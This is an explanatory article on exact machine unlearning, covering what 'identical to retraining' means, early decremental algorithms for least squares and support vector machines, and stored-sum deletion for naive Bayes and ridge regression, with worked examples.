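# Exact machine unlearning: what "identical to retraining" requires and how the first algorithms achieved it

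## What is exact unlearning, and why is retraining the standard?

Exact unlearning removes a training example from a trained machine learning model. The updated model must equal the one that training would have produced without the example or, if training uses random numbers, have the same probability distribution as that model. Computer scientists have studied the problem as "machine unlearning" since 2015, though statisticians solved special cases of it decades earlier. A request to remove an example, called a deletion request, may come from a person who no longer wants a company or research group to use their data, or from an operator who has found bad entries in a training set.

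### Why deleting a row is not enough

Training data are a collection of examples, often the rows of a table. In a medical dataset, each row might hold one patient's measurements and diagnosis. A learning algorithm A turns a dataset D into a model, written A(D). In this example, the model is a function that takes a new patient's measurements and predicts a diagnosis. Most models have parameters, which are numbers set during training that determine the function. A straight line has two, and a large neural network has billions. After training, most models can make predictions without the rows, so an operator can share the parameters without sharing the table.

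Some learning algorithms are deterministic, so the same data always give the same model. One example is least-squares regression, which picks the line or plane with the smallest sum of squared errors. Other algorithms are randomised, and two runs on identical data end in different models. The randomness can come from the starting values of the parameters or from a random choice of examples at each training step (Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues, 2022, *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning*). Retraining with such an algorithm can produce any of a range of models, some more probable than others, so the definition above has to refer to a distribution.

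If the operator then deletes one row from the table, the parameters do not change, because they were set by a training run that included it. The simplest case is an average. In an example from the statistics text *Influence and Outliers*, the mean of ten salaries is $86,506, and without the one unusually high salary it is a little over $53,473. If someone deletes that salary from the list but keeps reporting a mean of $86,506, the reported figure still depends on the deleted salary.

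The same thing happens with more parameters, only less visibly. Hoaglin and Welsch (1978), in *The Hat Matrix in Regression and ANOVA*, worked with data on ten wooden beams and predicted each beam's strength from its specific gravity and its moisture content. Least squares on all ten beams gives

strength = 10.302 + 8.495 × (specific gravity) − 0.2663 × (moisture).

Without beam 1, the three numbers become 7.592, 10.267 and −0.0731. That one row out of ten accounted for almost three quarters of the apparent effect of moisture. Other rows matter less. Leaving out beam 6, for example, moves the coefficients only about a quarter as far. In a table with a million rows, a single row will usually shift each parameter by very little. But the shift is rarely zero, and in general nobody can tell from the finished parameters which part of them came from which row.

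### Retraining on the remaining data

The obvious remedy is to remove the example, discard the old model and run the learning algorithm A again on the remaining data. Researchers call this naive retraining. If D−i is the dataset without example i, the new model is A(D−i).

Retraining without example i is correct for every learning algorithm, because example i is not an input to the new run and so cannot affect its output. Nobody has to inspect the model or prove a theorem about it. In *Making AI Forget You*, Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019) call retraining the trivial deletion operation, one that every algorithm supports. They note that even an algorithm that publishes its entire dataset as its "model" supports deletion in this sense, since it can publish the dataset again without the deleted row, although it offers no privacy.

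Retraining achieves exact unlearning only if the operator reruns every step that used the data, not just the last one. Many systems first select features, the properties of an example that the model will look at, by computing statistics over the training set. An operator who retrains the final classifier on an old feature list keeps a decision that the deleted example may have influenced. *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (Cao and Yang, 2015), the paper that gave the field its name, therefore treats feature selection and model training as separate steps that both need updating.

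Retraining without the deleted data is the standard for other methods because that data plays no part in training the new model. A faster procedure counts as exact if it produces the same distribution of models as retraining would.

Retraining can be slow and expensive. Cao and Yang trained a re-implementation of Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, on most of a collection of 142,350 malware samples and pages from 10,000 popular websites. Training took one day and two hours. Retraining to remove a single bad sample takes about as long, since the dataset has hardly shrunk. According to Mercuri and colleagues, retraining a modern deep learning model takes several weeks and sometimes costs millions of dollars.

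An operator can save money by collecting deletion requests and retraining once for the whole batch, but until then the old model, trained on the unwanted data, stays in service. Exact unlearning is difficult only because retraining takes so much computation. With unlimited computing power, operators would retrain after every request.

### Who asks for a deletion

Ginart and colleagues open their paper with an email that one of them had received from UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical records from half a million volunteers. UK Biobank wrote that some participants had withdrawn and asked that researchers stop using their data. By then, researchers had trained thousands of classifiers on the collection. A research group can delete a few rows from its own copy in minutes, but it is much less clear what it should do about the classifiers.

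Withdrawals of this kind are rare but keep occurring. Collins (2018), as head of UK Biobank, wrote to participants in *Information about the new General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)* that in the ten years or so since they joined, fewer than 800 of the 500,000 had left and asked for all their information to be deleted. Each request covers a tiny share of the data, but the requests arrive at different times, and retraining repeats the full training computation for each one.

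Today, removing a person's data mostly means removing it from the data files. UK Biobank's *Participant withdrawals on UKB-RAP*, a guide for researchers on its online platform, made processing withdrawals voluntary for projects from October 2025, with enforcement from 1 April 2026. On the day of an enforced withdrawal, researchers lose access to the population-level files that contain the person and to the project's database until they complete an update. The procedure has no step for models that they have already trained. Under *How can I leave the programme?* from Our Future Health, another British health programme, a full withdrawal leads to the destruction of a participant's data and samples, but the programme cannot remove them from research that has already started.

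Some of these requests have legal backing. In 2014 the European Union's highest court recognised a "right to be forgotten", and Cao and Yang report that Google had removed 171,183 links under the ruling by October of that year. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, took effect on 25 May 2018 and lets people withdraw consent to the use of their data under certain circumstances. These rules clearly apply to a search index or a customer table, but it is less clear whether they apply to a model's parameters. Ginart and colleagues cite legal scholars who thought that continuing to use a model trained on deleted data could be unlawful on some readings, and who doubted that AI systems could meet the law's aims at all.

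Apart from any legal right, a person may want their data deleted because models can leak private information. Cao and Yang cite a system that recommended doses of the blood thinner warfarin. Other researchers had shown that an attacker with the model and some demographic facts about a patient could infer the patient's genetic markers with up to 75% accuracy. Deleting a patient's data would not prevent all such inference, because a model that has learned a real link between dose and genes can be used to infer something about patients it never trained on.

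Corrupted training data give operators themselves a different kind of reason to want deletion. In one case that Cao and Yang describe, an attacker fed crafted network traffic to PolyGraph, a system that learns to recognise computer worms, and it stopped producing useful signatures. Once an operator has found the corrupted examples, the detector stays broken until retraining finishes. Privacy is not at stake here, so the operator cares about what the detector does and would probably be content with a model that merely behaved like the retrained one.

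Some entries are wrong. A member of Cao and Yang's laboratory lent a laptop to a friend, who used it to search for the quiz show "Jeopardy!". The owner later deleted the search from the history, but this did not remove whatever Google had inferred from it, and the owner's phone kept showing news about the programme.

### Removing a data point before 2015

Statisticians had long wanted to remove data points to see how much a result depended on them. Redoing the whole calculation was laborious, so they looked for ways to correct the old answer. *A Theorem in Least Squares* (Williams, 1972) addressed surveyors who decide, after a large adjustment, that a few observations look doubtful. Williams advised rerunning everything if there were few unknowns and a computer was available. If the system of equations was large and only a few observations had to be dropped, amending the estimates could be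 worthwhile instead.

Adding an observation to a fitted model is an older operation still. Riddell (1975), in *Recursive Estimation Algorithms for Economic Research*, traces updating a least-squares fit for one new observation back to Gauss in 1821, and the matrix identities that make the update convenient to several papers from around 1950. Engineers used such updates to track spacecraft, where on-board computers had too little storage to keep all past measurements. Reversing the same algebra removes an observation from the fit.

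For least squares, Hoaglin and Welsch give the correction in one line. Let β̂ be the coefficients of the full fit and β̂₍ᵢ₎ the coefficients without row i. Then

β̂ − β̂₍ᵢ₎ = (XᵀX)⁻¹ xᵢᵀ rᵢ / (1 − hᵢ).

X is the table of inputs and xᵢ is its i-th row. The residual rᵢ is the observed value minus the fitted one. The leverage hᵢ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly an observation pulls the fit towards itself. Everything on the right-hand side comes from the original fit, so the calculation doesn't need to revisit the other rows. For beam 1, the residual is −0.444 and the leverage is 0.418, so rᵢ/(1 − hᵢ) is −0.763, which is also the error the nine-beam equation makes when it predicts beam 1. Multiplying −0.763 by the matrix terms gives the changes in the three coefficients, and applying those changes gives the nine-beam equation quoted earlier.

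The correction is algebraically identical to refitting, so for linear regression this was exact unlearning, though it wasn't called that. It fails only when hᵢ is 1, where the full model in effect uses a whole parameter to fit one observation and the other rows cannot determine the coefficients by themselves.

Exact unlearning was just as easy for a few other methods. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, labels a new case by looking up the most similar stored examples. Its training data are the model, so deleting a row is enough to unlearn it.

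Support vector machines took more work. These are classifiers that separate two classes with a boundary and try to keep a wide margin on either side of it. Training gives every example a coefficient between 0 and a ceiling C. Examples safely beyond the margin get 0 and do not affect the boundary. Examples exactly on the margin generally get something in between, and those inside it or on the wrong side get C. In 2000 Cauwenberghs and Poggio, in *Incremental and Decremental Support Vector Machine Learning*, showed how to take an example out of a finished solution:

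- Lower the example's coefficient towards 0 and, as it falls, adjust the coefficients of the examples on the margin so that the conditions for the best boundary still hold for all the remaining data.
- If this pushes another example onto the margin or off it, update the groups and carry on.
- Stop when the coefficient reaches 0. The boundary is now the one that training without the example would have given.

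Deleting an example whose coefficient is already 0 takes no work. But the method has to store a matrix whose size grows with the square of the number of examples on the margin.

Cauwenberghs and Poggio called this "unlearning", but they wanted to run the leave-one-out test with less computation, not to remove a departing user's data. In this test, a researcher trains on all examples but one, checks the prediction for the missing one and repeats this for every example. Done directly, the test takes as many training sessions as there are examples, but with their method it takes roughly one more pass through the data. Hopfield, Feinstein and Palmer had already used the word in *‘Unlearning’ has a stabilizing effect in collective memories* (1983), for a process in a model neural network that they related to a theory of dream sleep.

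### What Cao and Yang added

By 2015, exact removal existed for a handful of algorithms, each with its own derivation, and was used mostly as a diagnostic tool. Cao and Yang proposed it as a requirement for systems in everyday use and set two goals for it.

Completeness is the degree to which the updated system's predictions agree with those of a retrained one. Unlearning is complete if the two systems give the same prediction for every possible input. In experiments, Cao and Yang measure the share of test inputs on which the two agree, counting shared mistakes as agreement. This measure compares only predictions, while later authors compared the models themselves.

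Timeliness is how much faster the update is than retraining. A method has to be judged on both completeness and timeliness, because retraining is fully complete but saves no time, and leaving the model unchanged takes no time but removes nothing. Cao and Yang still expected retraining to remain useful, since it may be faster when a request covers a large part of the training set.

They also offered a general method, whereas earlier work had treated each algorithm separately. The method rewrites the learning algorithm so that it uses the data only through a few sums, stores those sums, and subtracts the deleted example's share from each. It covers feature selection as well as training, and it allowed exact removal for techniques that had no decremental version before, such as a similarity measure that many recommendation systems use.

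Approximate unlearning, which Ginart and colleagues mention as a relaxation of their own definition, requires only that the updated model be close to the retrained one by some stated measure, such as a limit on how far the probabilities of the possible outcomes may differ. It can take much less computation than exact unlearning, but it leaves a difference that exact unlearning does not, and the operator has to show that this difference is small enough for the purpose.

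## What has to be identical to the retrained model?

With a deterministic learning algorithm, retraining on the remaining data can give only one model, A(D−i), and an exact update has to return that model. Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021), in *Remember What You Want to Forget*, use an average as their example. If the model is the mean w of n numbers and a deletion request names m of them, the operator computes

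new mean = n/(n − m) × (w − (sum of the m deleted numbers)/n).

The mean of 2, 4 and 9 is 5. Deleting 9 gives 3/2 × (5 − 9/3) = 3, which is the mean of 2 and 4.

Computers round their results, so the parameters from an update and from retraining can differ in the last digits even when they are algebraically equal. Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting by Rewriting*, deleted 1,000 examples one after another from a linear classifier. Its parameters were then within 6.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ of those of a retrained classifier, and the two made the same predictions on the test data. The researchers count this as exact.

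### When training uses random numbers

Equality is too strict a test for a randomised algorithm, because even retraining would usually fail it.

Cao and Yang dealt with this by loosening completeness, their measure of agreement between predictions. If training is randomised, they count an update as complete when the updated system is consistent with one that retraining could have produced. The measured score also depends on how representative the test inputs are, since two systems can agree on all of them and still differ on others.

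Their criterion also takes no account of probability, so an update that always returned the least likely of the possible retrained systems would count as complete. Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020), in *Descent-to-Delete*, describe the same weakness in SISA, a later method that splits the training data into parts and retrains only on the affected part. SISA's criterion requires only that retraining could have produced the model.

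Ginart and colleagues brought in the probabilities. They write R for the deletion operation, a procedure that takes the dataset, the current model and the number of the example to delete, and returns a new model. R is exact if, for every dataset D and every example i,

R(D, A(D), i) =ᵈ A(D−i).

The sign =ᵈ means "equal in distribution", which is to say that every possible outcome has the same probability on both sides. A deterministic algorithm always produces the same model from the same data, so for it the condition becomes plain equality again.

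For example, suppose A picks one of the training numbers at random and outputs it as a "typical" value. The data are 2, 4 and 9, and someone asks to delete 9. Retraining on the other two numbers would give 2 or 4, each with probability 1/2. Suppose R keeps the current model if it is 2 or 4, and draws again from 2 and 4 if it is 9. The result is 2 with probability 1/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/2, and the same goes for 4. So R is exact, although it leaves the model unchanged two times out of three. The same rule works for n numbers, since 1/n + 1/n × 1/(n − 1) = 1/(n − 1).

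Brophy and Lowd (2021), in *Machine Unlearning for Random Forests*, use Ginart and colleagues' condition for collections of decision trees. If (x, y) is the deleted example, with inputs x and label y, they require

P(A(D \ (x, y))) = P(R(A(D), D, (x, y)))

for each possible model, where D \ (x, y) is the remaining data. Comparing models one at a time works when there are finitely many of them. If the parameters can take any value on a continuous scale, each single model usually has probability zero, just as a random number between 0 and 1 has no chance of being exactly 0.5. The comparison then has to run over sets of models. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 187 papers, state the condition in this way: for any set S of parameter values, the updated model must fall in S with the same probability as the retrained one.

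The 2019 condition is still in use, for example as the definition of exact unlearning in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (Cianfarani and Cohen, 2026).

Ginart and colleagues compare exact deletion to perfect secrecy in cryptography, where an encrypted message reveals nothing about the original text. The classic way to get perfect secrecy is the one-time pad, a random key as long as the message, which is simple and correct but impractical. Retraining is a similarly simple, correct and impractical way to delete data. Unlike perfect secrecy, they argue, perfect deletion can be practical for some learning algorithms.

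### Predictions, parameters or saved state

A guarantee also depends on whether it compares the models' parameters or only their outputs. *Machine Unlearning* (Baumhauer, Schöttle and Zeppelzauer, 2020) defines unlearning as giving the updated model the same distribution over parameters as the retrained model. "Weak unlearning" requires only that their outputs have the same distribution. This may be enough against someone who can only query the model, but not against someone who can download the parameters.

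A model computes its predictions from its parameters, so if two procedures produce every set of parameters with the same probability, they also produce every pattern of predictions with the same probability. In *Adaptive Machine Unlearning*, Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021) give this as a reason to state their guarantee over models rather than over what the operator publishes.

The reverse does not hold. A neural network computes its output in stages called layers, and those between the input and the output are hidden layers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues start from two networks: the original, f, which trained on the deleted data, and any other network, g, which could be a properly retrained one. They extend one of g's hidden layers with everything f computes at that layer, and connect the additions to the output with weights of zero. The enlarged network gives exactly the same answers as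 g to every input, but anyone who looks inside it can still recover whatever they could have recovered from f.

Cao and Yang overlooked this gap. They wrote that if the two systems agree on every possible input, nobody can discover the deleted data, even by observing the features and the model, but agreement on predictions does not guarantee this. Their method achieves more than their definition requires. For algorithms that fix all their sums in advance, subtracting an example's contribution to those sums gives a model identical to the retrained one, including its parameters.

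A cruder version of the problem arises in practice when the aim is to make a classifier forget a whole class. Deleting the output for that class stops the classifier from predicting it but leaves every hidden layer unchanged. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this and 13 other methods on a network that reads handwritten digits, with 3 as the class to forget. Almost every method reduced accuracy on 3s to 0.6% or less. But with the output deleted, a simple classifier trained on the hidden layers could still identify 3s as well as before.

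Fast deletion methods usually save state from training, such as sums or counts, which can also depend on the deleted example. Ginart and colleagues therefore formally define a learning algorithm as outputting both a model and this saved state, which they call metadata, and they require a deletion to reproduce the distribution of both.

Neel and colleagues call an unlearning algorithm "perfect" if its whole internal state is indistinguishable from the state after retraining. Otherwise, only the published model has to be indistinguishable, and the operator may keep a "secret state" that still depends on the deleted data. Allowing a secret state gave them faster updates for some problems, but people then have to trust the operator to keep that state secure. Their guarantees are approximate, but the same choice arises with exact ones. An operator who retrains from scratch and publishes the new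 model, but keeps the old one in a backup, has met the condition only for the published model.

### One request or many

The 2019 condition covers the deletion of one example, but operators receive requests one after another. Ginart and colleagues therefore also consider a stream of requests. After each request, the operator's model must match retraining without any of the examples deleted so far.

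The single-deletion condition is enough to guarantee this, provided that it covers everything the deletion operation reads. Suppose a request to delete example i is followed by one to delete example j. After the first deletion, the operator holds a model with the same distribution as A(D−i). Applying the same procedure to two inputs with the same distribution gives outputs with the same distribution, so deleting j now gives the same distribution as retraining without i and then deleting j. By the definition, this is the distribution of a model trained without either example, whichever request came first.

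The argument fails if the training state is wrong. In the earlier example of the mean of 2, 4 and 9, suppose the system stores the sum, 15, and the count, 3. When someone deletes 9, the system publishes the correct mean, 3, and lowers the count to 2, but a bug leaves the stored sum at 15. The published model is still exact. When someone then deletes 4, the system computes (15 − 4)/1 = 11, but retraining on the only remaining number would give 2.

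The guarantee also assumes that people choose what to delete independently of the model, and it can fail if they choose after seeing the model. Gupta and colleagues extended the definition to sequences of requests that may depend on earlier models and may add examples as well as delete them.

A request can also name several examples at once, in which case the updated model is compared with one retrained without any of them. This matters when one person has contributed several rows. A patient who visited a clinic five times may have five rows in the table, and exactly unlearning one of them leaves the influence of the other four. Ginart and colleagues assumed for simplicity that each request concerns a single data point.

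### What a model can satisfy and still be useless

The learning algorithm A appears on both sides of the condition, so a deletion is exact only relative to a particular algorithm. Designers can therefore change the algorithm to make deletion easy, instead of looking for a fast deletion operation for an existing one. Ginart and colleagues pose the problem this way.

Brophy and Lowd did so with random forests. In a standard forest, each tree trains on a random sample of the rows, drawn with replacement, so a row may appear several times in one tree's data. This sampling, called bootstrapping, complicates deletion. Brophy and Lowd left it out after finding that it did not improve predictions in their experiments. Their deletions are exact with respect to a forest without bootstrapping, which differs slightly from a standard forest.

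A redesigned algorithm can also allow exact deletion without being useful. If it output the same model whatever the data, doing nothing would be a correct way to delete an example, but the algorithm would have learned nothing. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) raises a similar problem for an approximate definition, which a procedure could satisfy by producing the same distribution of models whatever its inputs. The remedy there is a separate condition that when a request names no examples, the procedure must leave the model close to what it was. For exact unlearning, too, a claim of exactness means little unless the redesigned algorithm's accuracy is reported with it.

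Exact deletion can make a model worse, even with a sensible algorithm. Sekhari and colleagues consider tosses of a fair coin, with heads recorded as 1 and tails as 0. The model is the mean of the tosses, and the right answer is 1/2. Suppose there are 100 tosses, half of them heads, and 20 deletion requests arrive, all for heads. Exact deletion gives 30/80 = 0.375, which is a poor estimate but a correct deletion, because retraining would give the same number.

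The condition also does not require privacy, so the algorithm that publishes its whole dataset still satisfies it, even though every remaining row is public.

### Why one model cannot settle the matter

In the toy example with 2, 4 and 9, the model is often 2 both before and after the deletion, so seeing a 2 doesn't show whether the operator ran the deletion or ignored the request. Exactness depends on how often the procedure produces each result, so a single result cannot confirm it.

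Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, found the same difficulty in neural networks. A network is usually trained in many small steps, each of which adjusts the parameters according to an average over a small batch of examples. Different batches can have almost the same average. An operator can therefore take the record of a training run and replace each batch that contained the deleted example with a batch that lacks it but leads to nearly the same step. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. It produces a training history without the deleted example that leads, up to a small error at each step, to the model the operator already had.

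They compare it to a Lego castle made of blocks borrowed from friends. When one friend wants a block back, the builder paints another friend's block to look the same, hands it over and leaves the castle standing.

Forging is a serious objection to any criterion that requires only that retraining *could* have produced the model, since an operator might then pass without changing anything. It is a much weaker objection to equality in distribution, which concerns how the operator arrived at the model. But it does mean that a person who receives only the finished parameters has to trust that the operator followed the procedure. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only at the level of the algorithm.

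### Deleting a label, an example or a concept

So far, deletion has meant removing a whole example. *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* (Tavory, Gade and colleagues, Meta, 2026) calls this instance deletion and distinguishes it from label deletion, which removes an example's label y but keeps its inputs x. Label deletion would suit a case where a doctor retracts a diagnosis and the clinic may keep the measurements. If the patient withdrew, both would have to be deleted.

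Their system sorts similar inputs into bins and stores sums and counts for each bin, which it uses to correct a simpler model's predictions. In one version, it learns the bins from the inputs of all the examples, without using their labels. Deleting a label is then exact, because subtracting the label's contribution from the sums gives the same predictions as rebuilding the sums without it. But deleting a whole example is not exact, because the position of the bins still depends on that example's inputs.

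In the other version, the system learns the bins and the simpler model from a small random subset, 0.5% of the data in the main experiments. An example outside the subset has no effect on the bins, and the system can remove it completely by subtraction. To remove an example inside the subset, the system has to rebuild.

A similar limit applies to models built on top of a network that someone else trained. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that exact deletion then covers only the data used in the later stage. The data used to train the original network is outside D, so the operator cannot remove it this way.

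An operator may want a model to lose a whole concept or behaviour, not just the influence of particular examples. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) reserves "unlearning" for that goal and calls the removal of specified examples "untraining". By these definitions, exact unlearning in the sense of Ginart and colleagues is untraining. If the remaining data contain other examples of the concept, the retrained model will probably still learn it, and an exact update then has to preserve it.

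### The relaxed definition

Approximate unlearning replaces equality with a bound. In the form that Neel and colleagues use, which comes from research on differential privacy, an update is (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set S of models,

Pr[updated model in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model in S] + δ,

and the same holds with the two models exchanged. With ε = δ = 0, this is exact unlearning. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, a set of models that retraining produces 20% of the time may come up between about 18.1% and 22.1% of the time after an update. Gupta and colleagues keep only the inequality shown here. They want to rule out results that would suggest the operator did not retrain, and they do not mind results that suggest the operator did.

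## How do stored sums let a model forget an example?

Cao and Yang's general method stores a few sums over the training data and subtracts a deleted example's contribution from each. They took the framework from an earlier theory of learning from mislabelled data and an earlier technique for spreading computation over several processors.

### Learning from averages

Training labels contain mistakes. For example, someone may mark a legitimate e-mail as spam. Such mistakes can ruin an algorithm that relies on single examples, such as one that drops a rule as soon as one e-mail contradicts it. Kearns (1998), in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries*, looked for a broad class of algorithms that still learn when each label is wrong with some fixed probability below 1/2.

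In Kearns's statistical query model, the algorithm has no access to individual examples and learns about the data only by sending queries to an oracle. Each query consists of a function and a tolerance. The function takes an example with its label and returns 0 or 1. For instance, it might return 1 if an e-mail is spam and contains the word "offer", and 0 otherwise. The oracle returns the probability that the function gives 1 for a randomly drawn example, with an error no larger than the tolerance. If the true probability is 0.30 and the tolerance is 0.02, the oracle may return any number from 0.28 to 0.32.

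Averages help because a known error rate distorts them predictably. Suppose 40% of e-mails are spam and each label is wrong with probability 0.1. The share of e-mails labelled "spam" is then 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42. Anyone who knows the error rate can recover the true share without knowing which labels are wrong, since (0.42 − 0.1)/(1 − 2 × 0.1) = 0.4. Kearns derived a correction of this kind for every possible query, so anything an algorithm can learn efficiently from statistical queries can also be learned efficiently from noisy labels. If the error rate is unknown, the algorithm can try many values and keep the result that agrees best with the examples.

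Kearns found that nearly all the problems then known to be efficiently learnable could be learned from statistical queries. One exception is parity, in which each example is a string of bits and its label records whether the number of 1s in some unknown subset of positions is odd. On random strings, the parity of any wrong subset matches the label half the time, so averages reveal almost nothing about which subset is right. A computer that sees the individual examples can find the subset by solving a system of equations. Jackson, in *On the Efficiency of Noise-Tolerant PAC Algorithms Derived from Statistical Queries*, reports that Blum, Kalai and Wasserman found a class that algorithms can learn efficiently despite noise but not from statistical queries.

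### From averages to sums

An average over a training set is a sum divided by the number of examples, and several processors can share the work of computing that sum. Chu, Kim and colleagues (2006), in *Map-Reduce for Machine Learning on Multicore*, used this to speed up training on multicore processors. Each core adds up the terms for its share of the data, and a last step adds the subtotals. They called this the summation form, applied it to ten common algorithms, and stressed that it computes the same result as the original algorithm, not an approximation.

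Chu and colleagues need no tolerance because they add up the examples actually in the training set, whereas Kearns's oracle estimates a probability for the whole population the examples come from.

Cao and Yang kept these exact sums after training so that they could subtract a deleted example's contribution. An oracle that answers only within a tolerance would not work. If the system had stored 0.32 for a share that is really 0.30, subtracting one example would leave the error in place, and retraining could produce a different error.

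### Why subtraction gives the retrained model

Cao and Yang treat the simplest case first. An algorithm is non-adaptive if its designer fixes all the queries before training starts. Call the functions in these queries g₁, …, gₘ. Training computes m sums,

Gₖ = gₖ(x₁, y₁) + gₖ(x₂, y₂) + … + gₖ(xₙ, yₙ),

and then produces the model from them as Learn(G₁, …, Gₘ). Here xⱼ stands for the inputs of example j and yⱼ for its label. The functions can return any numbers, not only 0 and 1. To delete example i, the system replaces every Gₖ with Gₖ − gₖ(xᵢ, yᵢ) and runs Learn again on the new sums.

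This deletion is exact. Each Gₖ has one term per example, so removing the term for example i leaves the sum of gₖ over the remaining data, which is what retraining would compute. Learn therefore receives the same inputs as in a retraining run and returns the same model. If Learn uses random numbers, a fresh run on these sums returns a model drawn from the same distribution as a retrained one. The saved sums also match those of a retrained system, so the next deletion is exact too.

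The argument fails if gₖ depends on the rest of the data. For example, gₖ might be 1 for e-mails longer than the training-set average. Deleting one long e-mail lowers the average, so other e-mails may now exceed it, and subtracting only the deleted e-mail's term would then give the wrong sum.

The operator also needs the deleted example, because the system cannot work out that example's terms from the totals. An operator who erases the row from the database before updating the model has nothing to subtract. Subtracting the row twice, or subtracting a row that was never in the training set, produces a wrong model without an error message.

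Any learning algorithm that ignores the order of its examples fits this form if the number of sums is unlimited. The system could keep a counter for every possible example, but those counters would amount to a copy of the dataset. The form is useful when a few sums are enough, because the work of deleting an example then does not grow with the size of the dataset.

### Counting words in e-mails

Naive Bayes, a simple method for sorting items into classes, needs only counts. A naive Bayes spam filter multiplies the share of e-mails that are spam by the share of spam that contains each word in the new message. It does the same for legitimate mail and picks the label with the larger product. The method is called "naive" because it treats words as independent within each class.

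Suppose the training set has 10 e-mails, of which 4 are spam. The word "offer" appears in 3 of the spam e-mails and in 1 of the 6 legitimate ones. The sender of one of the 3 spam e-mails containing "offer" asks for it to be deleted.

| Stored count | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All e-mails | 10 | 9 |
| Spam | 4 | 3 |
| Spam with "offer" | 3 | 2 |
| Legitimate with "offer" | 1 | 1 |

Each count is a sum of ones and zeros, so the deletion lowers the first three by 1. The probability of "offer" given spam goes from 3/4 to 2/3, and the probability of spam goes from 4/10 to 3/9. For a new message containing "offer", the filter previously compared 4/10 × 3/4 = 0.3 for spam with 6/10 × 1/6 = 0.1 for legitimate mail. It now compares 3/9 × 2/3 = 2/9 with 6/9 × 1/6 = 1/9. The odds of spam fall from 3:1 to 2:1, the same odds that training on the nine remaining e-mails would give.

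Cao and Yang's version of this example contains an error. They lower the number of spam e-mails by 1 but not the total number of e-mails, which here would give a spam share of 3/10 instead of 3/9. (They do lower the total when they update the share of e-mails that contain a word.) The share of legitimate mail would be 6/10, so the two shares would no longer add up to 1. Because both are too small by the same factor, the filter would still give every message the same label as a retrained filter, but its parameters would be different.

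If all four spam senders asked for deletion, the probability of "offer" given spam would become 0/0, just as it would after retraining. Practical systems avoid this by adding a small constant to each count. *Amnesia* (Schelter, 2020) does so, and deletion works as before because the designer chooses the constants in advance. Schelter also notes that the method extends to measurements such as temperature or weight. The system then keeps the mean and variance of each feature in each class, which it can calculate from a count, a sum and a sum of squares.

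### Choosing features again

A complete deletion also has to redo any feature selection. Zozzle, the malware detector that Cao and Yang modified, scores every candidate feature with a chi-squared test, which measures how strongly the presence of the feature goes together with the label. In the spam example, let a and b be the numbers of spam e-mails with and without "offer", and c and d the same for legitimate mail. With N e-mails in total, the score is

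χ² = N(ad − bc)² / ((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)).

Before the deletion, a, b, c and d are 3, 1, 1 and 5, and the score is 10 × 14²/576, or about 3.40. After it, they are 2, 1, 1 and 5, and the score is 9 × 9²/324 = 2.25. If the filter keeps words with a score above 2.71, which corresponds to 90% confidence that word and label are related, this deletion removes "offer" from the model.

Zozzle keeps a feature only if its score exceeds 10.83, the threshold for 99.9% confidence. Cao and Yang print the formula without the factor N, but then no score could exceed 1, so no feature would pass.

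A deletion can also push a feature that narrowly missed the selection threshold over it. The classifier then needs that feature's counts, so the system has to keep counts for every candidate feature, not only the selected ones. Cao and Yang's version of Zozzle does this. They describe the updated feature set as very similar to the old one, with a couple of features removed and added.

Without the extra counts, the system would have to go back to the training data whenever a new feature was selected. The classifier's queries would then depend on the results of the feature test, which would make the algorithm adaptive. By keeping counts for all the candidate features, the system has already made every query the classifier might need. This takes little storage for naive Bayes, which needs only a few counts per feature, but a method that uses products of features would have to store a number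 for every pair of candidates.

### Ridge regression

Ridge regression fits a line or plane as least squares does, but adds a penalty to keep the coefficients small. The penalty is a constant λ times the sum of their squares. The coefficients are

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy,

where X is the table of inputs with one row per example, y is the column of target values and I is the identity matrix. The data enter this formula only through XᵀX and Xᵀy, and both are sums over the rows:

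XᵀX = x₁ᵀx₁ + … + xₙᵀxₙ and Xᵀy = x₁ᵀy₁ + … + xₙᵀyₙ.

To delete row i, the system subtracts xᵢᵀxᵢ from the first and xᵢᵀyᵢ from the second, then solves for w again.

With a single input column, the two sums are ordinary numbers. Let the inputs be 1, 2 and 3, the targets 2, 3 and 7, and λ = 1. Then XᵀX = 1 + 4 + 9 = 14 and Xᵀy = 2 + 6 + 21 = 29, so w = 29/15, or about 1.93. Deleting the third row leaves sums of 5 and 8, so w = 8/6, or about 1.33.

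With d columns, solving the system from scratch takes about d³/3 operations, however small the request. If the system has stored the inverse of A = XᵀX + λI, it can correct the inverse instead. Write u for A⁻¹xᵢᵀ and h for xᵢu, which is the leverage from least squares with the penalty included. Since subtracting xᵢᵀxᵢ changes A in a very simple way, one can guess that the new inverse has the form A⁻¹ + c uuᵀ for some number c. Multiplying the guess by the new matrix gives

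(A − xᵢᵀxᵢ)(A⁻¹ + c uuᵀ) = I + (c − 1 − ch) xᵢᵀuᵀ.

The result has to be I, so c − 1 − ch must be 0, and c = 1/(1 − h). This is the Sherman–Morrison formula:

(A − xᵢᵀxᵢ)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ + uuᵀ/(1 − h).

Multiplying the new inverse by Xᵀy − xᵢᵀyᵢ gives the new coefficients, w − u r/(1 − h), where r = yᵢ − xᵢw is the residual of the deleted row. Hoaglin and Welsch gave the same correction for least squares without a penalty. In the small example, u = 3/15 = 0.2, h = 0.6 and r = 7 − 5.8 = 1.2, so the coefficient falls by 0.2 × 1.2/0.4 = 0.6, from 1.93 to 1.33.

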